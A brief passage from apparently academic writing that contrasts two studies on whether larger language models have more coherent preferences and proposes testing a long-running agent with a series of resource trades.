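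Mazeika et al. and Ajayi et al. reached different conclusions about whether larger language models are more coherent, and both groups analysed separate choices between written descriptions. To test the forecast more closely, researchers could offer a series of trades, with real resources at stake, to a system that acts over long periods, and see whether it ends up with less than it could have kept.
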